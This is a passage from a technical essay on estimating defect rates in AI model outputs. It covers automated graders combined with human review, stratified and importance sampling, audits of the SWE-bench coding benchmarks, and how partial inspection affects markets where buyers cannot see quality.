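Arawjo also tested the common practice of showing that a model agrees with people and then running statistical tests on its raw scores. With many agreement measures for numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk also remained with Cohen's kappa on pass-or-fail scores.

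A likely reason is that a grader in close agreement with people has little random error. If it also scores longer answers slightly higher, for example, there is little noise to mask that bias, and a system that writes longer answers appears significantly better. Grading more outputs makes the false result look stronger. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real model with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant finding that was entirely false, despite several precautions, including an ensemble of judges and two people scoring a random subset. Those human scores could have corrected the result if they had been used for more than reporting agreement.

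### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge with true labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A short calculation for pass-or-fail verdicts explains the factor of two. It assumes that fewer than half the outputs are defective, and it takes "no more accurate" to mean that the grader misjudges at least as many outputs as the model gets wrong, while still doing better than chance. If the model fails on a share *p* of outputs, the grader must then be wrong on at least *p* as well. Errors at that rate do the least harm when the grader catches every defect and raises one false alarm for each. Half the flags are then false, ρ² is (1 − 2*p*)/(2 − 2*p*), and each human label becomes as informative as 2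 × (1 − *p*) labels would be without the grader. This is always below 2, and at a 2% defect rate it is 1.96.

This limit applies to the example grader because it misjudges 3.3% of outputs, while the model gets only 2% wrong. The grader's factor of 1.37 is well below the maximum because it also misses defects. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theorem allows.

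The limit matters most for the newest models, because there is often no stronger model to judge them. It doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the audited model, for example because the grader can run the code or consult an answer key, or because the audited model is small and cheap. Kim's case, in which 65 reviews are as informative as 200, would need such a grader if the verdicts were pass or fail. The accuracy required rises as the audited model improves. At a 0.5% defect rate, the grader has to be right on more than 99.5% of outputs to avoid the limit.

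### Using human labels only to calibrate the grader

A developer could use all the human labels to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, instead of combining them with the grader's verdicts, and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the grader's average. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is better than reviewing the same number of outputs directly. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are defective, and about 98% when 2% are defective.

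None of seven current judges had an estimated accuracy high enough to beat human review on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so whether a judge can beat human review depends on the task as well as the judge.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ran a larger comparison. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, which produced 56 pairs and more than 400,000 verdicts. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels direct review and calibration would each need to reach the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in only six pairs. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct review would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as calibration. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images,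 calibration saved no labels for any pair.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether using it would reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often.

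The comparison also favours calibration because it ignores the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on. When Choi and colleagues included the price of the automated verdicts, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even amount, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. An expert's verdict on a long document would cost more than most of those amounts, but a quick check of a multiple-choice answer might not.

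These results are weaker evidence against combining the two sets of verdicts. A human label on a random output from the month provides information about both the defect rate and the grader, but calibration uses only the information about the grader. In the running example, 1,000 such labels give a standard error of 0.73 points if the developer uses them only to calibrate the grader, compared with 0.38 points in the best combination. Calibration alone would need about 2,600 well-chosen labels to match 1,000 direct reviews.

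### Reusing labels from another month

One advantage of calibration is that the labels can come from outputs other than the ones being audited. Lee and colleagues point out that teams often label a calibration set once and reuse it as new outputs arrive in batches of varying quality. In their simulation of this situation, the Rogan–Gladen correction performed better than prediction-powered inference.

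The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the grader's error rates to stay the same. The prediction-powered estimator needs the average difference between human and automated scores to be the same, and that changes with the defect rate even if the grader doesn't. Suppose the developer labelled 1,000 outputs last month and reuses those labels after one of two changes:

| Change this month | True defect rate | Rogan–Gladen, old labels | Prediction-powered, old labels | Prediction-powered, new random sample |
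| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect rate rises from 2% to 6% | 6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Grader's specificity falls from 97% to 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

(The table shows average results with a weight of 1. With last month's best weight of 0.35, the prediction-powered estimate in the first row would be only 3.1%, because it stays closer to the old human result.)

Lee and colleagues are right about the first row. Their argument doesn't count against an audit that draws a new random sample every month, because each sample then differs from that month's outputs only by chance. The disagreement is about whether the developer has the budget for new labels. If it doesn't, the audit's validity depends on whether the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

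An automated judge's error rates may often not stay constant when it grades AI agents, which work through many steps. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a public set of web-agent runs with expert labels. The judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't prove that length caused the difference. Still, an agent that takes more steps could change the judge's average error rates, much as longer answers can change those of human reviewers.

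They also derive the resulting bias exactly. In terms of defects, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is too high by

[*p* × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1).

For the second row of the table, this is 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.5 points. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a reliable fix. If the judge passes 85% of successful short runs and 30% of successful long ones, taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises the first rate to 94% and lowers the second to 22%, which widens the gap.

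In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues used the same pair of error rates to correct every agent's score. The bias reached 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Combining the automated verdicts with a random human audit kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

They also measured the judge's errors separately for 48 types of run, defined by length, kind of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the types that had enough labels covered only 21% of the new runs, and even with 4,800 labels the average error was 7.7 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the new runs kept the average error at or below 2 points. These results come from partly artificial data, and the method hasn't been tried on real agents with live judges, but the random audit works for a mathematical reason that doesn't depend on how realistic the simulation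 was.

### What it is worth to know the grader's error rates

A developer who audits with the same grader every month may already know its error rates fairly well. According to a formula from Shen and colleagues, knowing both rates exactly would cut the example's standard error from 0.38 to 0.08 points, because the developer could then rely on all 100,000 automated verdicts.

Even a small error in the assumed specificity biases the estimate. Treating the specificity as known improves the expected accuracy only if the assumed value is within about 0.3 percentage points of the truth. Estimating the specificity from the roughly 980 sound outputs in a sample of 1,000 leaves a standard error of 0.5 points, which is too large.

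This is why Shen and colleagues restrict the error rates to ranges instead of fixing them at single values. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labelled outputs. More labels narrow the ranges. When the ranges are wide, the result is close to that of a prediction-powered method. If the outputs aren't split into groups, the gain in accuracy is modest because the ranges come from the same labels that the estimate already uses. Ranges based on earlier months could help more, but only if the grader's errors are stable.

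### When the human labels are wrong too

All of these methods correct the automated grader towards the human verdicts, so if the reviewers are wrong, the estimate is wrong in the same way. Suppose the true defect rate is 2% and the human reviewers also have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The combined estimate then settles on the reviewers' apparent defect rate of 4.54%, and the developer has to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to recover the true rate. Choi and colleagues show how to extend the calculation to imperfect reviewers.

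Errors in the human labels also remove most of the benefit of the automated grader. If people and the model make independent mistakes, the squared correlation between their verdicts falls from 0.27 with perfect human labels to 0.07. After the correction, the standard error is 0.82 points, compared with 0.85 for the same reviewers without automated grades. The grader would also look much worse than it is. It catches 80% of true defects but would flag only about 30% of the outputs that the reviewers marked defective, since most of those are sound. A developer might replace it because it disagrees with the reviewers' false alarms. Choi and colleagues show that the developer can recover the grader's true error rates if the reviewers' error rates are known and the two make mistakes independently.

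The fix that takes the least work is probably to treat the grader as a second reviewer and have experts check every output that either it or the human reviewer flags, about 77 of the 1,000 in the sample. Replacing the original labels with the experts' verdicts removes the false alarms from the human labels. If the grader and the human reviewer make mistakes independently, on average less than one of the 20 defects is still missed. Defects that both people and the model tend to miss still lower the estimate, however many outputs people review.

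## Choosing which outputs people review

Once an automated grader has marked the whole month, the developer can use its marks to decide which 1,000 outputs people read. A uniform random sample gives every output the same 1% chance of review, whatever its mark. This allows a valid estimate, but reviewers will find only about 20 of the 2,000 defects. They will find far more by reviewing suspicious outputs, but the developer can then draw valid conclusions about the whole month only if they know how likely each output was to be chosen.

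### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

In the example, the grader flags 4,540 outputs, which contain 1,600 defects. The other 400 defects are among the 95,460 unflagged outputs. In stratified sampling, the developer draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, estimates the number of defects in each group, and adds the estimates. We again assume that the human reviewers make no mistakes.

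Neyman allocation divides the reviews among strata to minimize the standard error. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a defect rate *p*. The flagged outputs are 35% defective, so their standard deviation is 0.478, compared with 0.065 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying by size gives about 2,170 and 6,170, so 260 reviews go to flagged outputs and 740 to unflagged ones.

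| How people choose 1,000 outputs | Defects found | Standard error of the month's defect rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sample | 20 | 0.44 points |
| 45 flagged, 955 unflagged (in proportion to size) | 20 | 0.38 points |
| 260 flagged, 740 unflagged (Neyman) | 95 | 0.26 points |
| 800 flagged, 200 unflagged | 283 | 0.44 points |
| 1,000 flagged | 352 | No estimate |

The Neyman split is more precise than a uniform sample and finds more defects, and it doesn't have to be exact. Any number of flagged reviews from 100 to 500 keeps the standard error at or below 0.30 points, so last month's defect rates are accurate enough to plan the split. Reviewing 800 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs is in theory as precise as a uniform sample and finds 14 times as many defects. But a sample of 200 unflagged outputs has about a 43% chance of containing no defects, and the usual confidence interval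 then badly understates the uncertainty.

Reviewing only flagged outputs finds the most defects, but it would miss the 400 defects in unflagged outputs. Even reading all 4,540 flagged outputs would show only that the month's defect rate was at least 1.6%.

### How much stratifying can save

With the Neyman split, about 355 reviews are as precise as 1,000 uniform ones. Combining a uniform sample with the automated grades took 734 reviews to reach the same precision, so choosing the outputs better cuts that number by about half. Kim also studied stratified designs but found savings of at most 12.9%.

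The difference arises because Neyman allocation saves more when the ratio of variances between strata is larger. Kim's strata have equally variable human ratings and differ only in how well the model predicts them, so the relevant ratio is between the variances that the model leaves unexplained. In her most favourable case, the squared correlation is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, which leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in the first and 90% in the second, a ratio of 4.5. In the running example, the verdicts on flagged outputs have about 55 times the variance of those on unflagged ones.

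With squared correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, Kim's saving is barely 2%. Stratifying by topic or language is therefore hardly worthwhile if defects are about equally common in each group and the grader is only somewhat better in some groups than in others. Dividing the ratings badly among strata can also greatly increase the number needed. In one of her examples, the best design needs 94 human ratings, while another needs 195 for the same precision because it sends most of them to the stratum where the model is already reliable.

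### Weighting each review by its chance of selection

The Neyman sample contains about 95 defects in 1,000 reviews. That is a raw rate of 9.5%, nearly five times the true rate, because reviewers read flagged outputs far more often than unflagged ones. Inverse-probability weighting, which Kim traces to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), corrects for this. If an output had probability π of being reviewed, a defect found in it counts as 1/π defects:

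defect rate = (sum of 1/π over all defects found) / (number of outputs in the month).

A flagged output has a 260 in 4,540 chance of being reviewed, so each defect found among the flagged outputs counts as about 17.5 defects. An unflagged output has a 740 in 95,460 chance, so each defect found in that group counts as about 129. If reviewers find 92 defects among the flagged outputs and three among the unflagged ones, the estimated total is 1,607 + 387, or about 1,990 defects.

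The method is correct on average because an output with a 1% chance of review appears in one sample in 100 and then counts 100 times. This works for any selection rule, even if every output has a different probability, provided that the developer knows each probability and none is zero. Weighting can't correct for outputs that have no chance of being selected.

Very small probabilities of review cause a different problem by making the estimate vary widely from month to month. Suppose people review 990 flagged outputs and only ten unflagged ones. In 24 months out of 25, the ten contain no defects and the estimate is about 1.6%. In the other month, reviewers find one defect, which counts as 9,546 defects, and the estimate jumps to about 11%. The estimates still average 2% over many months, but no single month's estimate is useful.

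*Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a minimum audit probability and a log of the probability for every output. The log has to record the probability at the time of selection because it often can't be reconstructed later, especially if the selection rule has changed since.

### Complaints and escalations

When reviews come from complaints, the developer doesn't know how likely each output is to be reviewed, and that likelihood depends on whether the output is defective, which is what the audit is meant to measure. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 outputs are defective, and users complain about 10% of the defective outputs and 0.5% of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive 690 complaints, of which 200, or 29%, concern real defects. If users become more attentive and report 20% of defects, that share rises to 45%, although the model's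 quality hasn't changed. If users can't recognise a type of defect, the complaints may include no examples of it.

Escalations by staff or by an automatic rule have the same weakness. Ao and colleagues describe a firm that compares compliance systems by auditing suspicious cases and warn that this produces an unrepresentative sample. If a fixed rule escalates every output about medication, the developer knows that those outputs had a 100% chance of review, but all the others had none.

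Outputs that drew complaints can still form their own stratum. The developer could review all 690 of them and use the other 310 reviews on a random sample of the remaining outputs. This would find about 206 defects and give a valid estimate, but the standard error would be 0.75 points, which is worse than with a uniform sample. For the most precise estimate, the developer should use only about 23 reviews on outputs with complaints. The standard error would then be 0.43 points, hardly better than if the developer ignored complaints altogether. Complaints help the developer find defects but barely improve the estimate, because 90% of the defects are among the outputs nobody complained about.

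### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports and change requests in open-source projects. For each task, a model writes a fix that must pass tests hidden from the model. In February 2026, after the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

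According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, which makes 82:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned.
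- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered two others as well.
- The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit didn't include the other 362 tasks. They are 59.4% of the audited tasks, which o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are probably much more common among those tasks than among the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark's tasks were flawed, which the audit doesn't support.

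OpenAI's selection made sense for its own question, because flawed tests would hold scores down on tasks that models often fail. To estimate the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark, OpenAI could also have reviewed a random sample of the other 362 tasks. If the engineers had reviewed 50 of these and found no flaws, the 95% upper limit would have been about 20 flawed tasks among the 362, which would put the share for the full benchmark between 16% and about 20%.

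Selecting tasks that models fail also misses the opposite flaw, a test so weak that it accepts wrong solutions. Few of those tasks would appear among the 138, because models pass them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and applied them to the 30 best submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

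In July, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of them are broken, but the reviewers saw only part of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these flawed, and five software engineers judged 249 flawed. Those counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, but both percentages treat all 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

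Many of the tasks that passed OpenAI's screen were probably faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Even if these included all 286 that the screen had flagged, at least 194 had passed it. The revision may have applied a stricter standard, which would explain part of the gap. An earlier revision started from public reports of faulty tasks and collected only 119, so counting complaints would have given an even lower figure. OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders can't compare the audits task by task.

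### Ranking outputs by risk

A developer who mainly wants to find defects can rank outputs by how likely they are to be defective and review from the top. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Two small models answered each prompt five times, and an automated judge marked the answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from these results which kinds of prompt tended to fail, and to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answers. A separate run with 150 answers per prompt showed which of these prompts could produce unsafe answers.

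For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 apparently safe prompts produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer run. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of these 790 prompts, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7% of such prompts. A simple rule that ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed did nearly as well on both models. Ranking the longest prompts first was worse than chance for Qwen but better than chance for Gemma, so a rule that works on one model needs testing again on another.

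The longer run hardly changed Qwen's estimated rate of unsafe answers, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%, but it doubled the number of prompts known to fail, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but far too few to identify the risky prompts.

Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with a human grader on 80% of a sample of answers. A single false alarm among 150 answers was enough to mark a prompt as failing. Broadwater and Broadwater don't treat their risk scores as calibrated probabilities, so a developer can't add up the scores to get a defect rate.

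An auditor can still use such scores to set each output's chance of review, provided every output has a minimum chance. Inverse-probability weighting then gives a valid estimate even if the scores are poor. Random selection also makes it harder for producers who learn the rule to avoid review altogether.

### Directing reviews to where the grader is unreliable

Ao and colleagues direct human reviews to the kinds of output where an automated grader's score predicts the human verdict poorly. Reviewing outputs that are likely to be defective isn't always as informative. If the grader is almost always right about invented citations, for example, a person who checks those verdicts will mostly confirm what the developer already knows.

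Ao and colleagues consider a developer who uses a cheap but biased judge to choose the best of several models. Collecting more of the judge's scores can't fix the bias. To prove this, they describe two situations in which the judge's scores look exactly the same but a different model is best in each. In at least one of them, a developer who relies only on the judge picks the wrong model at least half the time.

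Ao and colleagues use prediction-powered inference with unequal review probabilities. After the judge scores an output, the developer sets the probability of human review based on the type of output, the judge's score and all earlier results. If a person reviews the output, the developer divides the difference between the human and automated scores by that probability and adds the result to the correction. An output that nobody reviews adds zero. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the average squared difference between human and automated scores for that kind of output. The developer must estimate those differences from earlier reviews, so Ao and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which every output has the same chance of review. They also use wider confidence intervals than usual because the developer checks the results after every review and stops when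 one model is clearly ahead.

In the running example, this rule would assign about 370 of the 1,000 reviews to flagged outputs, with a standard error of 0.31 points. That is slightly worse than the Neyman split because the correction starts from the grader's raw verdicts. Replacing each verdict with the defect rate of its group restores the split of 260 to 740 and the standard error of 0.26.

Ao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated models, with a human review costing 20 times as much as a score from an automated judge. Compared with reviewing a uniform 10% of outputs, the method cut the total cost by 48% to 50%, for example from 1,552 to 809 units. All the data were synthetic, and the judge overrated every model by the same amount, apart from random noise. The experiment therefore didn't test the case that motivates the method, where a judge is reliable in one language or topic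 and biased in another. Savings could be larger in that case, as Ao and colleagues expect, but they would depend on having enough reviews to learn where the judge is wrong.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Even a good stratified sample of 1,000 outputs is of little use for a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Estimating that failure's rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million outputs drawn uniformly at random. If the developer can generate new outputs and check them automatically, importance sampling may need far fewer. The developer oversamples the inputs most likely to cause failures, then divides the count for each failure by how many times more often its input came up in testing than it does in normal use.

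Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 times overall, and 80% of its failures come from 1% of inputs. The developer runs 10,000 tests and takes half of them from that risky 1%:

| Inputs | Share of normal use | Share of tests | Weight of each failure | Failures expected | Weighted failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

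The weight is the group's share of normal use divided by its share of the tests. The weighted failures add up to the true rate of one in 10,000. The developer sees about 40 failures instead of one, but the variance is only about 2.4 times smaller than with uniform testing because of the failures outside the risky group. Nine times out of ten, the tests include none of those failures and the estimate is too low. No split of tests between the two groups could cut the number needed by more than a factor of about 3.5.

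Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999% accuracy), applied this method to arithmetic word problems. They turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. To find the risky versions, they used the cross-entropy method, which starts with uniform draws and then makes the names and numbers that appear in failures more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mixed the result with 10% to 50% uniform draws so that every version had some chance of selection and no single failure got an enormous weight.

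The failures were often highly concentrated. In one template, gpt-oss-20b-low repeatedly made the same kind of multiplication error when taking 2/7 of a number, and problems with that fraction accounted for 82% of its failures. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template when the majority of its 16 answers counted as its result. With four answers on the same template, the factor was 1.06. Many of the other factors were between 1 and 5.

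The method saves little when failures are spread widely, which happens when a model is weak at a task or makes random slips. Majority voting removes the random slips, so the method may save less for a product that gives each user a single answer without voting. The experiments covered three fairly small models on problems with known answers. For real outputs, the developer would also need to know how often each kind of input occurs in normal use, because an error in that share would cause an error in the weights.

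### Making a rare failure more common

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) change the model instead of the inputs. Their method applies when a developer has trained a model to avoid a failure and still has the version from before that training. One test case is code that compares two secret tokens. Safe code takes the same time whatever the tokens are, while a plain equality test can leak information through its timing.

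To amplify the failure, ALE reverses the effect of the safety training and goes further in that direction. For each possible next token, it calculates

log *p*(α) = log *p*(before) + α × [log *p*(before) − log *p*(after)],

then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values should make the failure more common.

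ALE next looks for a value of α at which failures are common but haven't started to level off. It generates outputs at several values and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the earlier model's, which doesn't require anyone to label the outputs.

The last step estimates the original rate from about 1,000 labelled outputs at that value of α. In the token example, α was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The token probabilities of those failures also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line and extends the line back to the trained model. Over an extrapolation as long as from 12% to one in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

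Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs at rates that low.

They also applied importance sampling to the same labelled outputs, weighting each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs no straight line, but it works only if the amplified model fails in the same ways as the original. Five of the 12 results on longer pieces of code show how the two estimates differ:

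| Share of the original failures whose code also appeared after amplification | Straight-line estimate, as a multiple of the direct count | Importance-sampling estimate, as a multiple of the direct count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate about 1/77 of the true rate, and its 95% interval went no higher than 1/50. The interval can't account for kinds of failure that never appeared in the sample. An auditor wouldn't know the figures in the first column, because they come from the direct counts that ALE is meant to replace. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning, but in the third row both were far too low.

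All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code, and each estimated the rate of one specified failure on a fixed prompt. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions, which an outside auditor of a closed model usually can't get. In the running example, its labelling would take about one month's reviews. ALE is better suited to checking for a known danger before release than to auditing a month of varied outputs.

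## How partial inspection works in markets where buyers cannot see quality

So far the audit has taken the outputs as given. But when buyers cannot see the quality of work, that also affects who is willing to supply it. The buyer could be a customer choosing between developers' products, or a developer buying labels from annotators, software from vendors or answers from several competing models. Suppliers usually know more about their work than the buyer does, and good work usually costs more to produce.

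### How bad work drives out good

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how a market can be ruined when buyers cannot see quality. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Owners know whether their car is good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality and is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and so does the price.

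In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of *p*, owners offer only cars with a quality below *p*, which average *p*/2. Such a car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Buyers would lose on average at any price, so nobody trades.

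The same can happen with work. Suppose 100 suppliers each deliver one piece at a time. Sixty do good work, worth 10 to a buyer, and 40 do bad work, worth 2. Buyers compete until the price equals the expected value of a piece, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Bad work costs less than 2 to supply. Good work costs 7 for 20 of the good suppliers, 6.5 for another 20, and 6 for the remaining 20.

| Good suppliers | Bad suppliers | Price | Who leaves |
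| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 6.80 | Good suppliers with a cost of 7 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.00 | Good suppliers with a cost of 6.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 4.67 | Good suppliers with a cost of 6 |
| 0 | 40 | 2.00 | Nobody |

All the good suppliers leave, although each could have produced work worth 10 at a cost of 7 or less. Economists call this adverse selection. Akerlof explains that a seller who offers good work gets little of the benefit, because good work raises average quality and so the price every seller receives.

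Good suppliers leave only if their costs are above the average value of the work. If 98% of the work were good, as in the running example, the price would be 9.84 and suppliers with a cost of 7 would stay. So adverse selection is a danger mainly where bad work is common or good work is barely profitable. Estimating the defect rate accurately doesn't prevent it. If an audit correctly showed that 60% of the work was good, the buyer would offer 6.8 and good suppliers would start to leave.

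### Inspecting a fraction of the work

Now suppose every good supplier has a cost of 7, so they all leave at a price of 6.8. To keep them, the buyer reviews a random fraction *f* of the work before paying and rejects whatever the grader flags, without paying for it. All accepted work sells at the same price, reviewed or not. For now, reviews are free.

The buyer accepts a piece of good work with probability *k* = 1 − *f* × (1 − specificity) and a piece of bad work with probability *m* = 1 − *f* × sensitivity. If a share *q* of the work supplied is good, the good share of the accepted work is

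*qk* / (*qk* + (1 − *q*)*m*).

The price is 2 plus 8 times this share. Good suppliers receive it only for accepted work, so they stay if *k* times the price is at least 7.

With a perfect grader, the price reaches 7 when 62.5% of accepted work is good. Reviewing 10% of the work is enough, because it removes four of the 40 bad pieces and leaves 60 good pieces out of 96.

The example grader, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, requires an audit fraction of about 15%. Per 100 pieces, the audit removes 4.8 bad ones and 0.27 good ones, and the price rises to 7.03. Good suppliers get paid for 99.55% of their work, so they earn an average of almost exactly 7 per piece.

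This audit raises the price enough to keep good suppliers, but it doesn't drive out bad ones. Bad suppliers still get paid for 88% of their work, so they receive an average of 6.19 for each piece, which is worth only 2. They gain a lot from the audit, because the price would have fallen to 2 if the good suppliers had left.

As with removing defects, the result depends on the fraction reviewed, not the number of reviews. A 1% audit raises good suppliers' average income only from 6.80 to 6.81, even if it has 1,000 reviews and estimates the defect rate well.

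### When no audit fraction is enough

False alarms hurt good suppliers directly, because they lose the whole payment for a piece that cost them 7. A modest drop in specificity therefore greatly increases the amount of reviewing needed:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Audit fraction that keeps good suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 97% | 15% |
| 80% | 90% | 26% |
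| 80% | 85% | 48% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 75% | None |
| 30% | 97% | 57% |

When specificity is below about 82%, a small audit leaves good suppliers worse off than no audit. At 80%, for example, reviewing a tenth of the work lowers their average income from 6.80 to 6.78, because the payments they lose to false alarms outweigh the rise in price. Below about 79%, even reviewing everything doesn't bring their income up to 7. No smaller fraction does either, because income is a convex function of the fraction audited, so it is highest when either nothing or everything is audited.

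Even if the buyer reviews everything with the example grader, good suppliers are paid only 8.76 on average, so any with higher costs leave even though their work is worth 10. If only half the work is good at the start, the required audit fraction rises from 15% to 56%, and if less than about 28% is good, no fraction is enough. A buyer therefore has to start inspecting before many good suppliers have left. Once they have all left, the price is 2 whatever the audit fraction, and the buyer would have to offer more than the current work is worth to bring them back.

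Reviews also cost money, which has to come out of the price. If each review costs 0.5, the example grader needs an audit fraction of about 24%. If each costs 1, it needs 54%. Above a cost of about 1.2, again no fraction is enough.

Part of the difficulty is that the buyer pays the same price for all accepted work. If the buyer instead pays 9.03 for work that has passed a review (its expected value) and 6.8 for unreviewed work, the required audit fraction falls from 15% to about 10%, because good suppliers pass more often and so receive the higher price more often.

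### Imperfect tests and certificates

Under certification, buyers pay more for work that has passed a check. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978), suppliers with above-average products can get a certificate instead of leaving the market. The best supplier goes first, because the average price undervalues its work most. That lowers the average quality of the uncertified work, which gives the next-best supplier a reason to get a certificate, and so on. In the worked example, good suppliers would pay up to 3 for a perfect certificate, which is the value of their work minus its cost.

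Economists have disagreed about whether this still happens when the test makes mistakes. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that an imperfect certificate stops the process, so good and bad suppliers never separate completely. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* replies that complete separation is possible if the model explicitly includes buyers' decisions about whether to buy.

Mason and Sterbenz, in *Imperfect Product Testing and Market Size* (1994), found that an imperfect test can make adverse selection worse. They also found that a small rise in the cost of the test can increase the profits of high-quality sellers, and that a small improvement in its accuracy can increase the profits of low-quality ones.

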